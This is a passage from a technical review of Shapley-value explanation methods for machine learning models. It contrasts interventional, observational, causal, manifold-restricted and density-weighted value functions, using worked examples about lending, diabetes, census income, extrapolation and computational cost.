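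The two methods differ when features interact. Asymmetric values always add x₁ before x₂, so x₁ gets no credit for effects that appear only once x₂ is known. DAG-SHAP can add the direct arrow from x₁ to the output after the one from x₂. In the XOR case with a zero-strength link, DAG-SHAP gives 1/6 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. These values are closer to the original 1/4 each than the asymmetric values are, but the link still changes the attributions even though it has no effect.

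Sun and colleagues report that DAG-SHAP had the smallest error in all their tests. On simulated data with a neural network, its mean error was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for the interventional expectation and 31.0 for the observational one. But they had to define the correct attributions themselves, which they did by splitting features into copies with one outgoing arrow each and computing asymmetric causal values. Crediting features is then the same as crediting arrows, so the benchmark favours DAG-SHAP by design.

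They also say that the interventional expectation lacks causality. But they define causality as attribution according to changes in f under "appropriate interventions", and the interventional expectation has that property if the interventions are on the program's inputs.

For models with thousands of inputs, even approximate Shapley values can be too slow to compute. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead builds on integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline to the explained input and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. The causal version needs a causal diagram and a surrogate model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. When a feature moves along the line, its causes receive credit for the part of the movement that the surrogate predicts.

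For f = 2x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the surrogate predicts 0.8 of the change in x₂ from x₁. The attributions are therefore 1.6 for x₁, all of it indirect, and 0.4 for x₂. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up the unused-feature rule. In their simulations, it ranked features by their real causal effects about as accurately as causal Shapley values did, and took minutes instead of hours. That test suits their goal of finding the proteins that regulate a gene, but a method could do well on it while misreporting which inputs f uses.

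### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Some methods replace f with the real outcome Y. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) defines v(S) as the expected value of Y after setting the features in S. This definition requires both a causal diagram and the equations that link its variables. The paper treats "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as names for the same quantity. Sun and colleagues correctly distinguish them, because causal Shapley values concern the output of f rather than Y.

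An example from Martin and Haufe shows how much this difference matters. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading rises by 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 if the patient has diabetes. A good model should use both glucose and carbohydrate, because a large breakfast can explain a high reading. At a glucose reading of 130, raising the carbohydrate input from 30 to 60 grams lowers the predicted probability of diabetes from about 97% to under 25%.

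Martin and Haufe show that causal Shapley values give large breakfasts negative credit, and they call this false because one breakfast does not prevent diabetes. The negative credit is correct as a statement about f, which lowers its prediction when the carbohydrate input rises, though it would be false as a statement about the world. An explanation that gave carbohydrate zero credit would omit the model's dependence on it.

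Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, measures how much seeing one feature reveals about Y after setting the others. It assigns zero to carbohydrate but a nonzero value to glucose, which is a sign of diabetes but not a cause. Do-Shapley values are zero for both, because neither causes diabetes. cc-Shapley requires the causal diagram, and its attributions need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

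Under some conditions, changing a model's inputs does reveal causes in the world. Cheng and colleagues consider the average change in a model's prediction when one binary input changes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. They prove that a non-zero average means the input is a direct cause of the outcome if the model matches the true probabilities, the data are faithful to the causal diagram, no relevant variable is missing, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. The diabetes model fails the last condition because diabetes raises glucose.

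If a direct cause is missing from the data, a feature that it affects can stand in for it and receive a non-zero average without being a cause itself. Cheng and colleagues consider this useful because the feature still indicates a real cause. If a missing cause has no such stand-in and no observed cause of its own, they advise against any causal interpretation. Their conditions require much less knowledge of the causal diagram than the other methods do, because the user only has to know which features come before the outcome.

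## What the observational expectation is faithful to

The unused-feature rule and the causal argument both depend on the assumption that an explanation should describe how f responds when someone changes its inputs. Supporters of the observational expectation instead want to describe what the model does on real data and how much each feature's value reveals about the output.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) say that v(S) should resemble the model's output for the explained input when we know only the features in S. They choose the observational expectation because it is the guess at that output with the smallest expected squared error.

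Suppose we have to guess the score of one of the lender's ten applicants, knowing only that she has a high income. Of the five applicants with a high income, one scores 580 and four score 700. As a guess for these five, the observational value, 676, has a mean squared error of 2,304, while the interventional value, 640, has a mean squared error of 3,600.

From this point of view, KernelSHAP is a poor approximation, and Aas and colleagues warn that it can be completely wrong when features are highly dependent. They compared it with their own estimate of the observational values on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk the most under their method lowered it the most under KernelSHAP.

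This shows how much the choice can matter, but not which explanation is right. Their simulations do not settle that either, because they treat the observational attributions as the true ones, just as the experiments by Janzing and colleagues treated the interventional attributions as true. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational definition as standard, which is not an argument for it.

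### Models that agree on every realistic input

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that models that behave alike on real data should receive the same explanation. They also object to using unrealistic inputs, which led to wrong explanations in their outlier-detection experiment.

Their argument starts from the fact that real features often constrain each other. If d hidden factors determine n features with almost no noise, the features satisfy n − d equations. For two features that are always equal, the equation is x₁ − x₂ = 0. Adding or subtracting the left-hand side of such an equation from one of the model's inputs has no effect on real data, where it equals zero, but can change the output elsewhere. For example, subtracting x₁ − x₂ from the input of the model f = x₁ turns it into f = x₂. Any of the n − d expressions can be added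 to any of the n inputs, so a model can have many alternatives that give the same output on real data.

Observational values are the same for the whole family, because they use only the outputs for inputs that occur. Interventional values can differ. Consider again the lender whose applicants all have either a high income and low debt or a low income and high debt, now in equal numbers. The original model, the income-only model and a similar debt-only model all give the first group 700 and the second 500. For an applicant who scores 700, the attributions of income and debt are:

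| Model | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| Income only | 100 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Debt only | 0 and 100 | 50 and 50 |

Frye and colleagues say that observational values represent the model's dependence on the information in each feature, whereas its "algebraic dependence" can be misleading. The three models are different functions that give the same outputs for the applicants, not one function written in three ways, as the word "algebraic" suggests. Two formulas for the same function, such as x₁ + x₁ and 2x₁, always have the same interventional attributions.

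The table also shows that when features are redundant, no method can satisfy the unused-feature rule, the efficiency axiom, and equal treatment of models that agree on the data all at once. A method that treats the three models alike must give them the same pair of attributions. The unused-feature rule requires debt to get zero in the income-only model and income to get zero in the debt-only model, so both attributions would have to be zero. But the efficiency axiom requires them to add up to 100.

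Like the observational expectation, the method in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives up the unused-feature rule for equal treatment. It limits the interventional expectation to inputs on the data manifold. In the paper's experiments, its values were robust to changes in the model's outputs off the manifold and stayed fairly close to the ordinary interventional values, with some loss of causal accuracy. For the lender's applicants, this method would also give 50 and 50 for all three models.

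*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) extends the argument to models that agree only approximately, which matters in practice because two trained models rarely agree exactly. If two models both fit the data well, their observational attributions are similar. The root mean square difference between their attributions for a feature, taken over the data, is no larger than the root mean square difference between their outputs. Interventional attributions have no such guarantee, because two models can give almost identical outputs on the data but very different outputs on the new combinations of feature values that the interventional expectation creates.

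### Two networks with similar predictions

Frye and colleagues are especially concerned about sensitive features. If the other features determine a person's sex, someone can replace a model's sex input with a formula that computes sex from those features. The new model doesn't use the sex field but gives the same output for every real person. The interventional attribution of sex becomes zero, while the observational one does not change. Frye and colleagues consider the zero a problem because they think the two models have the same gender bias.

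One test used data on about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. A neural network used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and was right 85% of the time. A second network had the same accuracy and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. Averaged over the data, the interventional value for sex was near zero in the second network but not in the first. The observational values were similar for both.

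The networks disagreed about roughly 700 people, and even where they predicted the same class, their probabilities may have differed. The near-zero interventional attribution is correct if changing the sex field hardly affects the second network's output. In that case, the observational attributions hide a real difference between the networks.

Whether two such models have "the same gender bias" depends on the definition of bias. Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness criteria correspond to different meanings of "irrelevant". Demographic parity requires a model's output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so two models with the same output for every real person either both meet this criterion or both fail it. Individual fairness, as Raskutti and colleagues formalise it, requires the output to stay the same when only the attribute changes. One of the two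 models can meet this criterion while the other fails. It is therefore a mistake to take a zero interventional value as evidence of demographic parity, or a nonzero observational value as evidence that the model uses the sex field.

### Explanations of a nearly perfect model

Observational values also have a simple meaning when the model is very accurate. Let $f_y(x)$ be the model's probability that input x belongs to class y, and suppose that it equals the true probability p(y | x). Then

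$$v_{\mathrm{obs}}(S)=\sum_z p(y\mid x_S,z)\,P(z\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S).$$

The second step follows from the law of total probability. The result no longer contains f. It is the true probability of class y among inputs that share the known values, so each attribution measures how much a feature's value helps predict the real outcome.

For example, suppose a model correctly gives high-income applicants a 90% chance of repaying if their debt is low and a 60% chance if it is high. Four of the five high-income applicants among the lender's original ten have low debt. The observational value for a high income is (4 × 0.9 + 0.6)/5 = 0.84, which is the true repayment rate of high-income applicants. The interventional value is 0.75, because half of all ten applicants have low debt. High-income applicants would repay at that rate only if their debts were typical of the whole population.

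Frye and colleagues checked this result on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. Its ten yes-or-no features recorded whether the person had taken other drugs, such as ecstasy and mushrooms. It was correct on 82% of the test data. Because there were so few possible combinations of answers, the researchers could estimate the observational values directly by averaging the forest's output over people who matched the known features.

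They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and defined v(S) as that forest's accuracy. The resulting Shapley values measure how much accuracy each feature adds on average when it becomes available for training. These values agreed with the observational values of the original forest, averaged over the data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly followed the interventional values, which is further evidence that it estimates the observational ones poorly.

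The agreement makes sense because a good forest trained only on the features in S also estimates p(y | x_S). Sundararajan and Najmi list retraining and the observational expectation as separate methods, but the two methods converge as the models approach the true probabilities. The experiment covers one small dataset and compares averages, so it does not show that explanations of individual predictions would agree as closely.

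The observational values also predicted the original forest's outputs from partial information more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.044 compared with 0.063 for the interventional values. This is not independent support, because the observational expectation is by definition the prediction with the smallest mean squared error.

The retraining result supports the claim that observational values show which features predict the outcome. But it weakens the claim that they explain a particular model, because 1,023 of the 1,024 forests were not the one under study. Attributions that can be reproduced so well from other models mostly describe the data. That is useful to someone who wants to learn about the world, as in the gene-discovery experiment by Chen and colleagues.

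Observational attributions always depend on the model's outputs. If a model gives everyone the same output, all its observational attributions are zero, however well the features predict the real outcome. If it makes systematic errors on real inputs, the attributions reflect those errors. The observational expectation is therefore faithful to the model's behaviour on real data, and it describes the data themselves only to the extent that the model is accurate.

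### Finding proxies for a sensitive feature

Crediting a feature the model does not use can be useful to an auditor. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this "indirect influence" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, and mention redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, which discriminates by race without using race directly. If a model does this, the interventional attribution to race is zero. The observational attribution can be nonzero, because race is correlated with the neighbourhoods the model does use.

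In the mortality example from Chen and colleagues, body mass index also received observational credit, although the model did not use it. If the developers had excluded body mass index because it was sensitive, they could tell from this credit that the other features still carried some of its information into the predictions.

To get such a warning, the auditor needs data on the excluded feature, which a company may not have collected. The credit also does not show which of the model's features act as proxies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to find proxies, such as analysing the correlations directly.

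Raskutti and colleagues detect proxies by asking whether a feature contains information about the protected attribute that the remaining features lack. This identifies individual proxies but can miss duplicates. If two features are identical, neither adds information to the other, so the test flags neither, even if they reveal the protected attribute exactly. The test also does not involve the model f, so it cannot show whether a proxy affects the model's output.

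### The effect of adding a feature to the explanation

The mortality example also showed the cost of such credit, which is that including an unused feature changes the other observational attributions. The change can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the lender's records also contain a salary band that always matches the applicant's income, and the model does not use it. For the applicant who scores 700, among the original ten, the attributions are:

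| Expectation | Features in the explanation | Income | Debt | Salary band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Income and debt | 58 | 50 | Not included |
| Observational | All three | 33.3 | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| Interventional | Income and debt | 64 | 44 | Not included |
| Interventional | All three | 64 | 44 | 0 |

Adding the salary band moves debt from second place to first under the observational expectation, even though debt's average gain falls. Debt adds 76 points when it is the first known feature, but only 24 once income or the salary band is known. The average falls because debt is the first known feature in half of the orders with two features, but in only a third with three. Kumar and colleagues derive this change of weights for any model with a duplicated feature. They warn that two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers if only one included a copy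 of a sensitive feature.

Combining related features afterwards does not fix this. Aas and colleagues suggest summing the attributions within each group of dependent features, which makes long lists easier to read. In this example, income and the salary band add up to 66.7 points, compared with 58 for income alone. Restoring the original 58 and 50 requires treating income and the salary band as a single player before computing the Shapley values.

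If one feature is known to cause its copy, asymmetric Shapley values also solve part of the problem, though Kumar and colleagues state that they solve all of it. If income must come before the salary band, the salary band gets zero, but income gets 66.7 points and debt gets 41.3, compared with 58 and 50 in the two-feature explanation. The numbers differ because the salary band changes how often debt comes first.

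An auditor looking for proxies can avoid the problem by using v({i}) − v(∅), the gain from knowing the suspected feature alone. For the salary band, this is the average score in that band minus the average score of all applicants, 676 − 592 = 84 points. It stays the same whatever other features the explanation includes. This measure can miss information that appears only when the feature is combined with others, but it is easier to interpret than a Shapley value.

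### Information carried and features used

Critics reply that a feature can carry information about an output without helping to produce it. Even Aas and colleagues write that crediting a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Yet one of their simulations includes a feature that doesn't affect the outcome but is correlated with nine that do. By their definition, such a feature generally has nonzero true attributions, even if the model ignores it. They can avoid a contradiction only if "influence" means that knowing the feature changes the expected prediction. Janzing and colleagues insist that a feature has influence only if f depends on it.

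An example from *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* shows the difference between the two meanings. The model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. All features are standardised and jointly normal, and x₃ is independent of the other two. The paper measures a feature's importance over the whole dataset by how much the feature reduces the mean squared error in predicting the output.

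The term 2x₁ has a variance of 4. Knowing x₂ alone removes 0.8² = 64% of this, or 2.56. Once x₁ is known, knowing x₂ removes nothing more. The observational importance of x₂ is the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28, and x₁ gets the remaining 2.72. Under the interventional expectation, x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets 0. The paper concludes that the two expectations answer different questions. But it also describes its observational results as valid statements about "model-internal feature use", which cannot be right for x₂ because the model does not use it.

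The value of 1.28 also combines the information x₂ gives about the output by itself with the information it adds when the other features are known. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate notions of relevance. They prove that, for sufficiently smooth functions and non-redundant features, a feature adds information about the output beyond all the others if and only if the function depends on it. The credit an unused feature receives therefore comes entirely from coalitions that lack some of the other features.

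The only reason to give x₂ credit in this example is to show what its value reveals about the output. The argument about models that agree on real data does not justify the credit, because x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Every combination of values can therefore occur, and two different continuous functions cannot agree on all of them, so real data can distinguish a model that uses x₂ from one that does not.

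The critics' reply has less force if the features are fully redundant, as with the lender's two kinds of applicants, because whether the model uses income or debt makes no difference to any current applicant. It starts to matter when one feature changes without the other. Suppose an applicant with a low income and high debt scores 500 and wants to know whether paying off her debt would help. Her new score would be 540 under the original model, 500 under the income-only model and 700 under the debt-only model. The interventional attributions of her high debt are −40, 0 and −100 for these three models, while the observational attribution is −50 for all of them, so she cannot use it to work out which result to expect.

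## The objection that the model is queried on unrealistic inputs

The interventional expectation keeps the known values of one applicant and fills in the rest from another, so it can depend on scores that no applicant ever receives. Some of these combinations are rare, and others are impossible. Critics object that the model's outputs for such inputs are arbitrary and that any explanation based on them is therefore unreliable.

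### How mixing rows creates impossible inputs

Suppose a model uses people's age and whether they have a driving licence to predict how far they travel each week, and 70% of the people in the background data have a licence. To explain the prediction for a ten-year-old, we need a value for the coalition that contains only age. The interventional expectation sets everyone's age to 10 and leaves their licence status unchanged, so 70% of the inputs in the average are ten-year-olds with a driving licence.

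Unrealistic inputs can include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, two examples that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that drawing each missing feature separately, as Quantitative Input Influence does, makes the problem worse. In *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler think users cannot trust an explanation that relies on such inputs.

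The training data do not determine the model's output for a ten-year-old with a licence. A learning algorithm chooses f by f's errors on the training data, which include no such child, so a different output for this input would leave those errors unchanged. Suppose every child in the data has no licence and travels 20 km a week, and every adult has one and travels 200 km. A decision tree can fit these data perfectly with a single split. For a child with a licence, it predicts 20 km if it splits on age and 200 km if it splits on the licence. A forest with equal numbers of both trees predicts 110 km.

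Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, found this mechanism in random forests. They simulated an outcome equal to x₁ plus a little noise, and added a second feature, x₂, that had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Near the data, the forests' output depended mainly on x₁. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, some trees extended their predictions from the data at one end and some from the data at the other, so the output also depended on x₂. Neural networks failed in a different way, with the outputs of 100 networks varying much more in the empty regions than near the data.

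Such outputs can distort measures of importance. Hooker and colleagues ran another simulation in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, and two features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. They shuffled one feature's values at a time and measured how much the model's error increased. Shuffling produces the same kind of input as the interventional expectation does when all features but one are known. Forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above three others with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked the features correctly because the true relationship was linear, so the fitted model was also accurate where there were no data. The distortion therefore required both correlated features and a flexible model.

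Sarpong and Commey credit Aas and colleagues with the objection that unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large attributions. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in data on Boston house prices, where the average price is about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). For one house, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features predicted a price of 6.0, close to the actual 8.8. But SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of 448. Some of the mixed inputs used to compute this attribution had predicted prices near −1,000. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the regression explained more of the variation in the test data than a neural network or a random forest did. Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect on the explanations of those two models.

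Because accuracy on real data does not depend on these outputs, someone could also build a biased model that looks harmless on unrealistic inputs.

### Extrapolation errors and different questions

Whether this is a fault in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of the same paper, called the shuffling methods flawed. The later version says they can be misleading for its purpose, which is to estimate how important each feature is in the true relationship between the features and the outcome. A forest that wrongly depends on x₂ in the empty regions gives a bad estimate of this. Hooker and colleagues contrast this purpose with a "model audit", which only summarises the behaviour of a fixed model. An audit should therefore report the forest's dependence on x₂.

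They also point out that shuffling ignores correlation even when the function is known exactly, so unexpected results need not come from extrapolation errors. Borgonovo and colleagues took the true weighted sum from the ten-feature simulation and calculated each feature's importance using only realistic replacement values. The importance of x₁ was 0.17 when it was independent of x₂ and 0.03 when their correlation was 0.9. Unrestricted shuffling of the same function gives 0.17 in both cases. The difference cannot be an extrapolation error, because no trained model was involved. It arises because x₂ already carries most of the information in x₁. A large change after restricting the inputs therefore does not by itself show that a model extrapolated badly.

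The same problem affects a simulation from September 2026. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Agostino Gnasso calls extrapolation "a genuine cost" of the interventional expectation when the question is which features carry information, and illustrates this cost with simulations. The relevant simulation uses the earlier example, f = 2x₁ + x₃, in which the unused feature x₂ has an observational importance of 1.28 and an interventional importance of 0. Gnasso estimated both in 60 simulated datasets of 500 inputs each. The observational method found x₂ significant in all 60 datasets, and the interventional method did so in 5% of them.

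But f is a fixed formula in this simulation, not a trained model, so it is correct everywhere. The two methods disagree only because they compute different quantities, and the simulation therefore does not measure error from extrapolation. Measuring that error would require comparing a trained model's interventional importances with those of the true function, as Hooker and colleagues did for importances computed by shuffling.

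### The outlier experiment

Frye and colleagues say that interventional values evaluate a model where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved". To show that this leads to wrong explanations, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features. For 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, which was 0 or 1. The remaining 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which detects outliers by how easily random splits separate them from other points, classified every point correctly.

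Frye and colleagues then explained the forest's output for the outliers. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and about two-thirds were wrong at the highest. Observational explanations were wrong much less often at every noise level.

According to this objection, the interventional expectation misassigns credit because it queries the model on mixed inputs. Suppose an outlier has five 1s followed by fifteen 0s, and only the seventh feature is known. Its value is 0, which is normal by itself. The interventional expectation puts this 0 into complete rows from the data, about half of which are all 1s. Those rows then have a single 0 among 1s, so they look like outliers. The seventh feature therefore gets credit for outliers that the method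 created.

A simplified detector shows how much of the problem comes from mixing alone. Let the detector output 1 if the features disagree and 0 if they all agree, and ignore the noise and the rare outliers in the background data. Under the interventional expectation, a coalition has a value of 1/2 if its known features all agree and 1 if they disagree. Under the observational expectation, the values are 0 and 1, because known features that agree imply a normal point. The empty coalition has a value of 0 in both cases. The attributions are:

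| Feature | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five deviating features | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Each of the other fifteen | 0.033 | 0.017 |

Both expectations rank the five deviating features first. Mixing narrows the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of three but does not reverse the order. The wrong rankings in the experiment must therefore also depend on noise and on how the particular forest scored the mixed inputs. If an odd value in the seventh feature changed the forest's score more than an odd value in the second, a higher attribution for the seventh would describe the forest correctly.

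The experiment cannot rule this out, because its correct answer comes from the process that generated the data, which made the first five features deviate. Perfect classification shows that the forest separated the two kinds of points, but not that it relied equally on all five features or ignored irregularities elsewhere. The result is good evidence that the observational expectation better shows why a point is unusual in the data, but weak evidence that the interventional expectation misdescribes the forest.

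Frye and colleagues also give an example that does not depend on a disputed correct answer. They used Shapley values to divide up the accuracy of a neural network that classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as young or old from closely related measurements of length and weight. One feature's interventional share was large and negative, while the observational shares were positive. The negative share may be a correct average over mixed inputs, but it does not mean that the feature made the network less accurate on real abalone. Someone who wants to divide up accuracy on real data should not include inputs that never occur.

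### When outputs for unrealistic inputs are useful

One reply to the objection is that f's output on an impossible input is still a fact about f. This is true, but the fact matters only if the user needs it and can recover it from the attributions.

Take again the lender with equal numbers of two kinds of applicants, who score 700 with a high income and low debt and 500 with a low income and high debt. Let a be the model's score for a high income with high debt, and b its score for a low income with low debt. No applicant receives either score. For an applicant who scores 700, the interventional attributions are

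$$\phi_{\mathrm{income}}=50+\frac{a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_{\mathrm{debt}}=50-\frac{a-b}{4}.$$

In the original model, a is 580 and b is 540, which splits the 100 points into 60 and 40. Changing a and b can produce any other split without changing any applicant's score.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a related result for data in which two features are always equal. For a class of functions that are constant within each cell of a grid, interventional SHAP values are uninformative at every input and for any sample size, because the function can take any value where there are no data. When the data cover the whole grid, interventional SHAP values are informative.

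An applicant who asks why she scored 700 when others scored 500 therefore learns little from the split of 60 and 40. She learns that a is 40 points higher than b, which has no bearing on how the model scores her or any other current applicant.

The unrealistic outputs matter more to someone whose own input may soon be unlike any in the data, such as the earlier applicant who is thinking of paying off her debt. Her new score would be b, but the attributions depend on a − b. If the lender raised both a and b by 60 points, her new score would be 600 instead of 540, but all the attributions would stay the same. She would do better to ask for the model's output on her new input.

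Developers can also use these outputs to find faults. A predicted price of −1,000 suggests that the Boston regression could fail badly on a new house with an unfamiliar combination of features. The attribution of 448 was a sign of this, but Borgonovo and colleagues found the cause by plotting the individual predictions behind it.

The reply is most convincing when the aim is to audit which inputs a model uses. If changing only the field for sex changes the output, the model depends on that field, even if no real person matches the altered record. Testing a program on unusual inputs is a normal way to find out how it works. The objection therefore rules out reading interventional attributions as a description of how the model behaves on real people, but it doesn't rule out using them to investigate f as a function.

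### Restricting the average to realistic inputs

Some methods try to avoid unrealistic inputs while keeping the interventional approach. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) tests a stratified version on motor-insurance data that include each driver's age and Bonus Malus score, which is low for safe drivers. For a few very young drivers, the stratified values gave the lowest score, 50, a strongly negative attribution, while the standard interventional values did not. The paper suggests that someone so young must be an extremely safe driver to have such a low score. The stratified values also included a causal adjustment, so the difference may not come only from avoiding extrapolation.

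The method in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, called ManifoldShap, is more general. Two of the paper's three authors, Patrick Blöbaum and Lenon Minorics, had earlier argued for the interventional expectation with Janzing. The user chooses a region M of realistic inputs, for example all those whose probability density exceeds some threshold. The method then discards every mixed input outside M and averages over the rest. If the features take only a few possible values, and the intervention is on the program's inputs, the value function is

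$$v_{\mathrm{man}}(S)=\frac{\sum_{z:\,(x_S,z)\in M} f(x_S,z)\,P(X_{\mathrm{rest}}=z)}{\sum_{z:\,(x_S,z)\in M} P(X_{\mathrm{rest}}=z)}.$$

Unlike the observational expectation, it weights the remaining replacements by their frequency in the whole population. The paper proves that no other way of drawing replacements from within M comes closer to the interventional distribution in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

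The choice of M can change the attributions substantially. Among the lender's original ten applicants, two combinations of income and debt have four applicants each and the other two have one each. If M contains all four combinations, ManifoldShap gives the usual interventional attributions of 64 for income and 44 for debt. If M contains only combinations that describe more than 10% of applicants, the two rare ones are excluded and the attributions become 50 and 50. They add up to 100 instead of 108 because the starting point is the average score within M (600) rather than the overall average (592).

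ManifoldShap satisfies the unused-feature rule only if the realistic region M contains every combination of the values it permits for each feature separately. M usually lacks some of these combinations when features are strongly correlated, which is the case the method was designed for. The paper defends this gap with the argument about models that agree on realistic inputs.

In one simulation, the paper explained the function f = x₁ for 500 inputs, with an unused feature x₂ that had a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. The authors then altered f outside a region that held 99.9% of the data, so that it depended strongly on x₂ there. They counted how often x₂ received a larger attribution than x₁:

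| Method | Original function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

For the original function, the observational figure was more than 30%. ManifoldShap was thus less accurate than the interventional expectation before the change but much more stable after it. An exact calculation on the unaltered region would not have changed, so the rise from 4% to 10% probably reflects errors in estimating the region.

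### Weighting outputs by their probability

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the unrealistic inputs but give them little weight. Their joint baseline method starts from Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a reference input r, and multiplies each output by the probability density p of the mixed input:

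$$v_{\mathrm{joint}}(S)=f(x_S,r_{\mathrm{rest}})\,p(x_S,r_{\mathrm{rest}}).$$

They prove that the joint baseline value is the only value function that meets a set of axioms about the model f and the density p. One of these axioms, strong robustness, limits the effect of changes to f where data are scarce. If a change to f, multiplied by p, is at most ε everywhere, then no coalition's value may change by more than a fixed multiple of ε. The joint baseline value changes by at most ε because it is the product of f and p at a single input.

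The observational expectation fails this test. It divides by the probability of the known values, so a small ε can have a large effect if those values are rare. If an applicant's exact income almost never appears in the data, every input with that income is also rare, and those inputs determine the value of knowing her income. The observational expectation ignores impossible inputs, but for unusual people it still depends on inputs the model rarely saw in training.

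The uniqueness proof is a less persuasive reason to use the joint baseline method because the axioms treat f and p alike. They require v to be linear in each, which leads naturally to their product, so the attributions explain that product rather than f.

In the ten-applicant example, an applicant who scores 700 is compared with a reference applicant who has a low income and high debt. Four of the ten applicants have the first applicant's combination of income and debt, four have the reference applicant's, and one has each of the other two combinations. Each coalition value is a score multiplied by the share of applicants with that combination: 500 × 0.4 = 200 with nothing known, 580 × 0.1 = 58 with only income known, 540 × 0.1 = 54 with only debt known, and 700 × 0.4 = 280 with both known. Income receives 42 and debt receives 38, which add up to 80, although the two applicants' scores differ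 by 200 points.

The method can give a feature credit even when the model's output doesn't depend on its inputs. Suppose the model gives everyone a score of 600, and the reference applicant has a low income and low debt. Only one applicant in ten matches this reference, so the value with nothing known is 600 × 0.1 = 60. With income known, the value is 600 × 0.4 = 240, and learning the debt doesn't change it. Income therefore receives 180, whereas the observational expectation would give both features zero.

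Conversely, a feature can get zero attribution even though it is the only one the model uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives the example of two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f, so the product of the model and the density depends only on x₂, and x₁ gets zero.

An experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They explained an image classifier's outputs for 50 images, then removed the pixels with the highest attributions first. They scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. The joint baseline method was best at reducing the product of output and density, scoring 0.207 compared with 0.27 for Baseline Shapley. But Baseline Shapley was better at reducing the classifier's output alone, scoring 0.504 compared with 0.549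 for the joint baseline method.

The two compromises give up different properties:

| Value function | When an unused feature is certain to get zero | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Always | f(x) minus the average output |
| Observational | If the feature is independent of the others | f(x) minus the average output |
| ManifoldShap | If M restricts each feature separately | f(x) minus the average output within M |
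| Joint baseline | If p does not depend on the feature either | f(x)p(x) − f(r)p(r) |

ManifoldShap is the better compromise for explaining a model because it still averages the model's own outputs and gives attributions in the same units as the score. Its results depend on where the user draws the boundary of the region M, so anyone who reports them should also say how they chose M and whether a slightly larger or smaller region would change the ranking.

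## Computing the two expectations and the errors this adds

The examples so far had two or three features and a few rows of data, so we could calculate both expectations exactly. Most real models have more features, many of them continuous, so we have to estimate both. The interventional estimate needs only the model and a sample of data. The observational estimate also needs a way to work out which values of the missing features are likely.

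### Pasting known values into background rows

The interventional estimate works as it did for the ten applicants: overwrite the known features in every background row, run f on the altered rows and average the outputs. With n features, 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions need this treatment, since the empty and full coalitions are easy. The number of model calls is therefore

$$\text{explained inputs}\times\text{background rows}\times(2^{n}-2).$$

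Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) explained 250 predictions of models with eight features in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They used 250 replacement rows for each of 254 coalitions, which required 250 × 250 × 254 = 15,875,000 model calls. That many calls took about 3 seconds of processor time for a linear model and about 40 minutes for a random forest.

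To save time, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. The default sample size in SHAP is twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 2,088 for 20 features. TreeSHAP's interventional version doesn't sample coalitions, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows.

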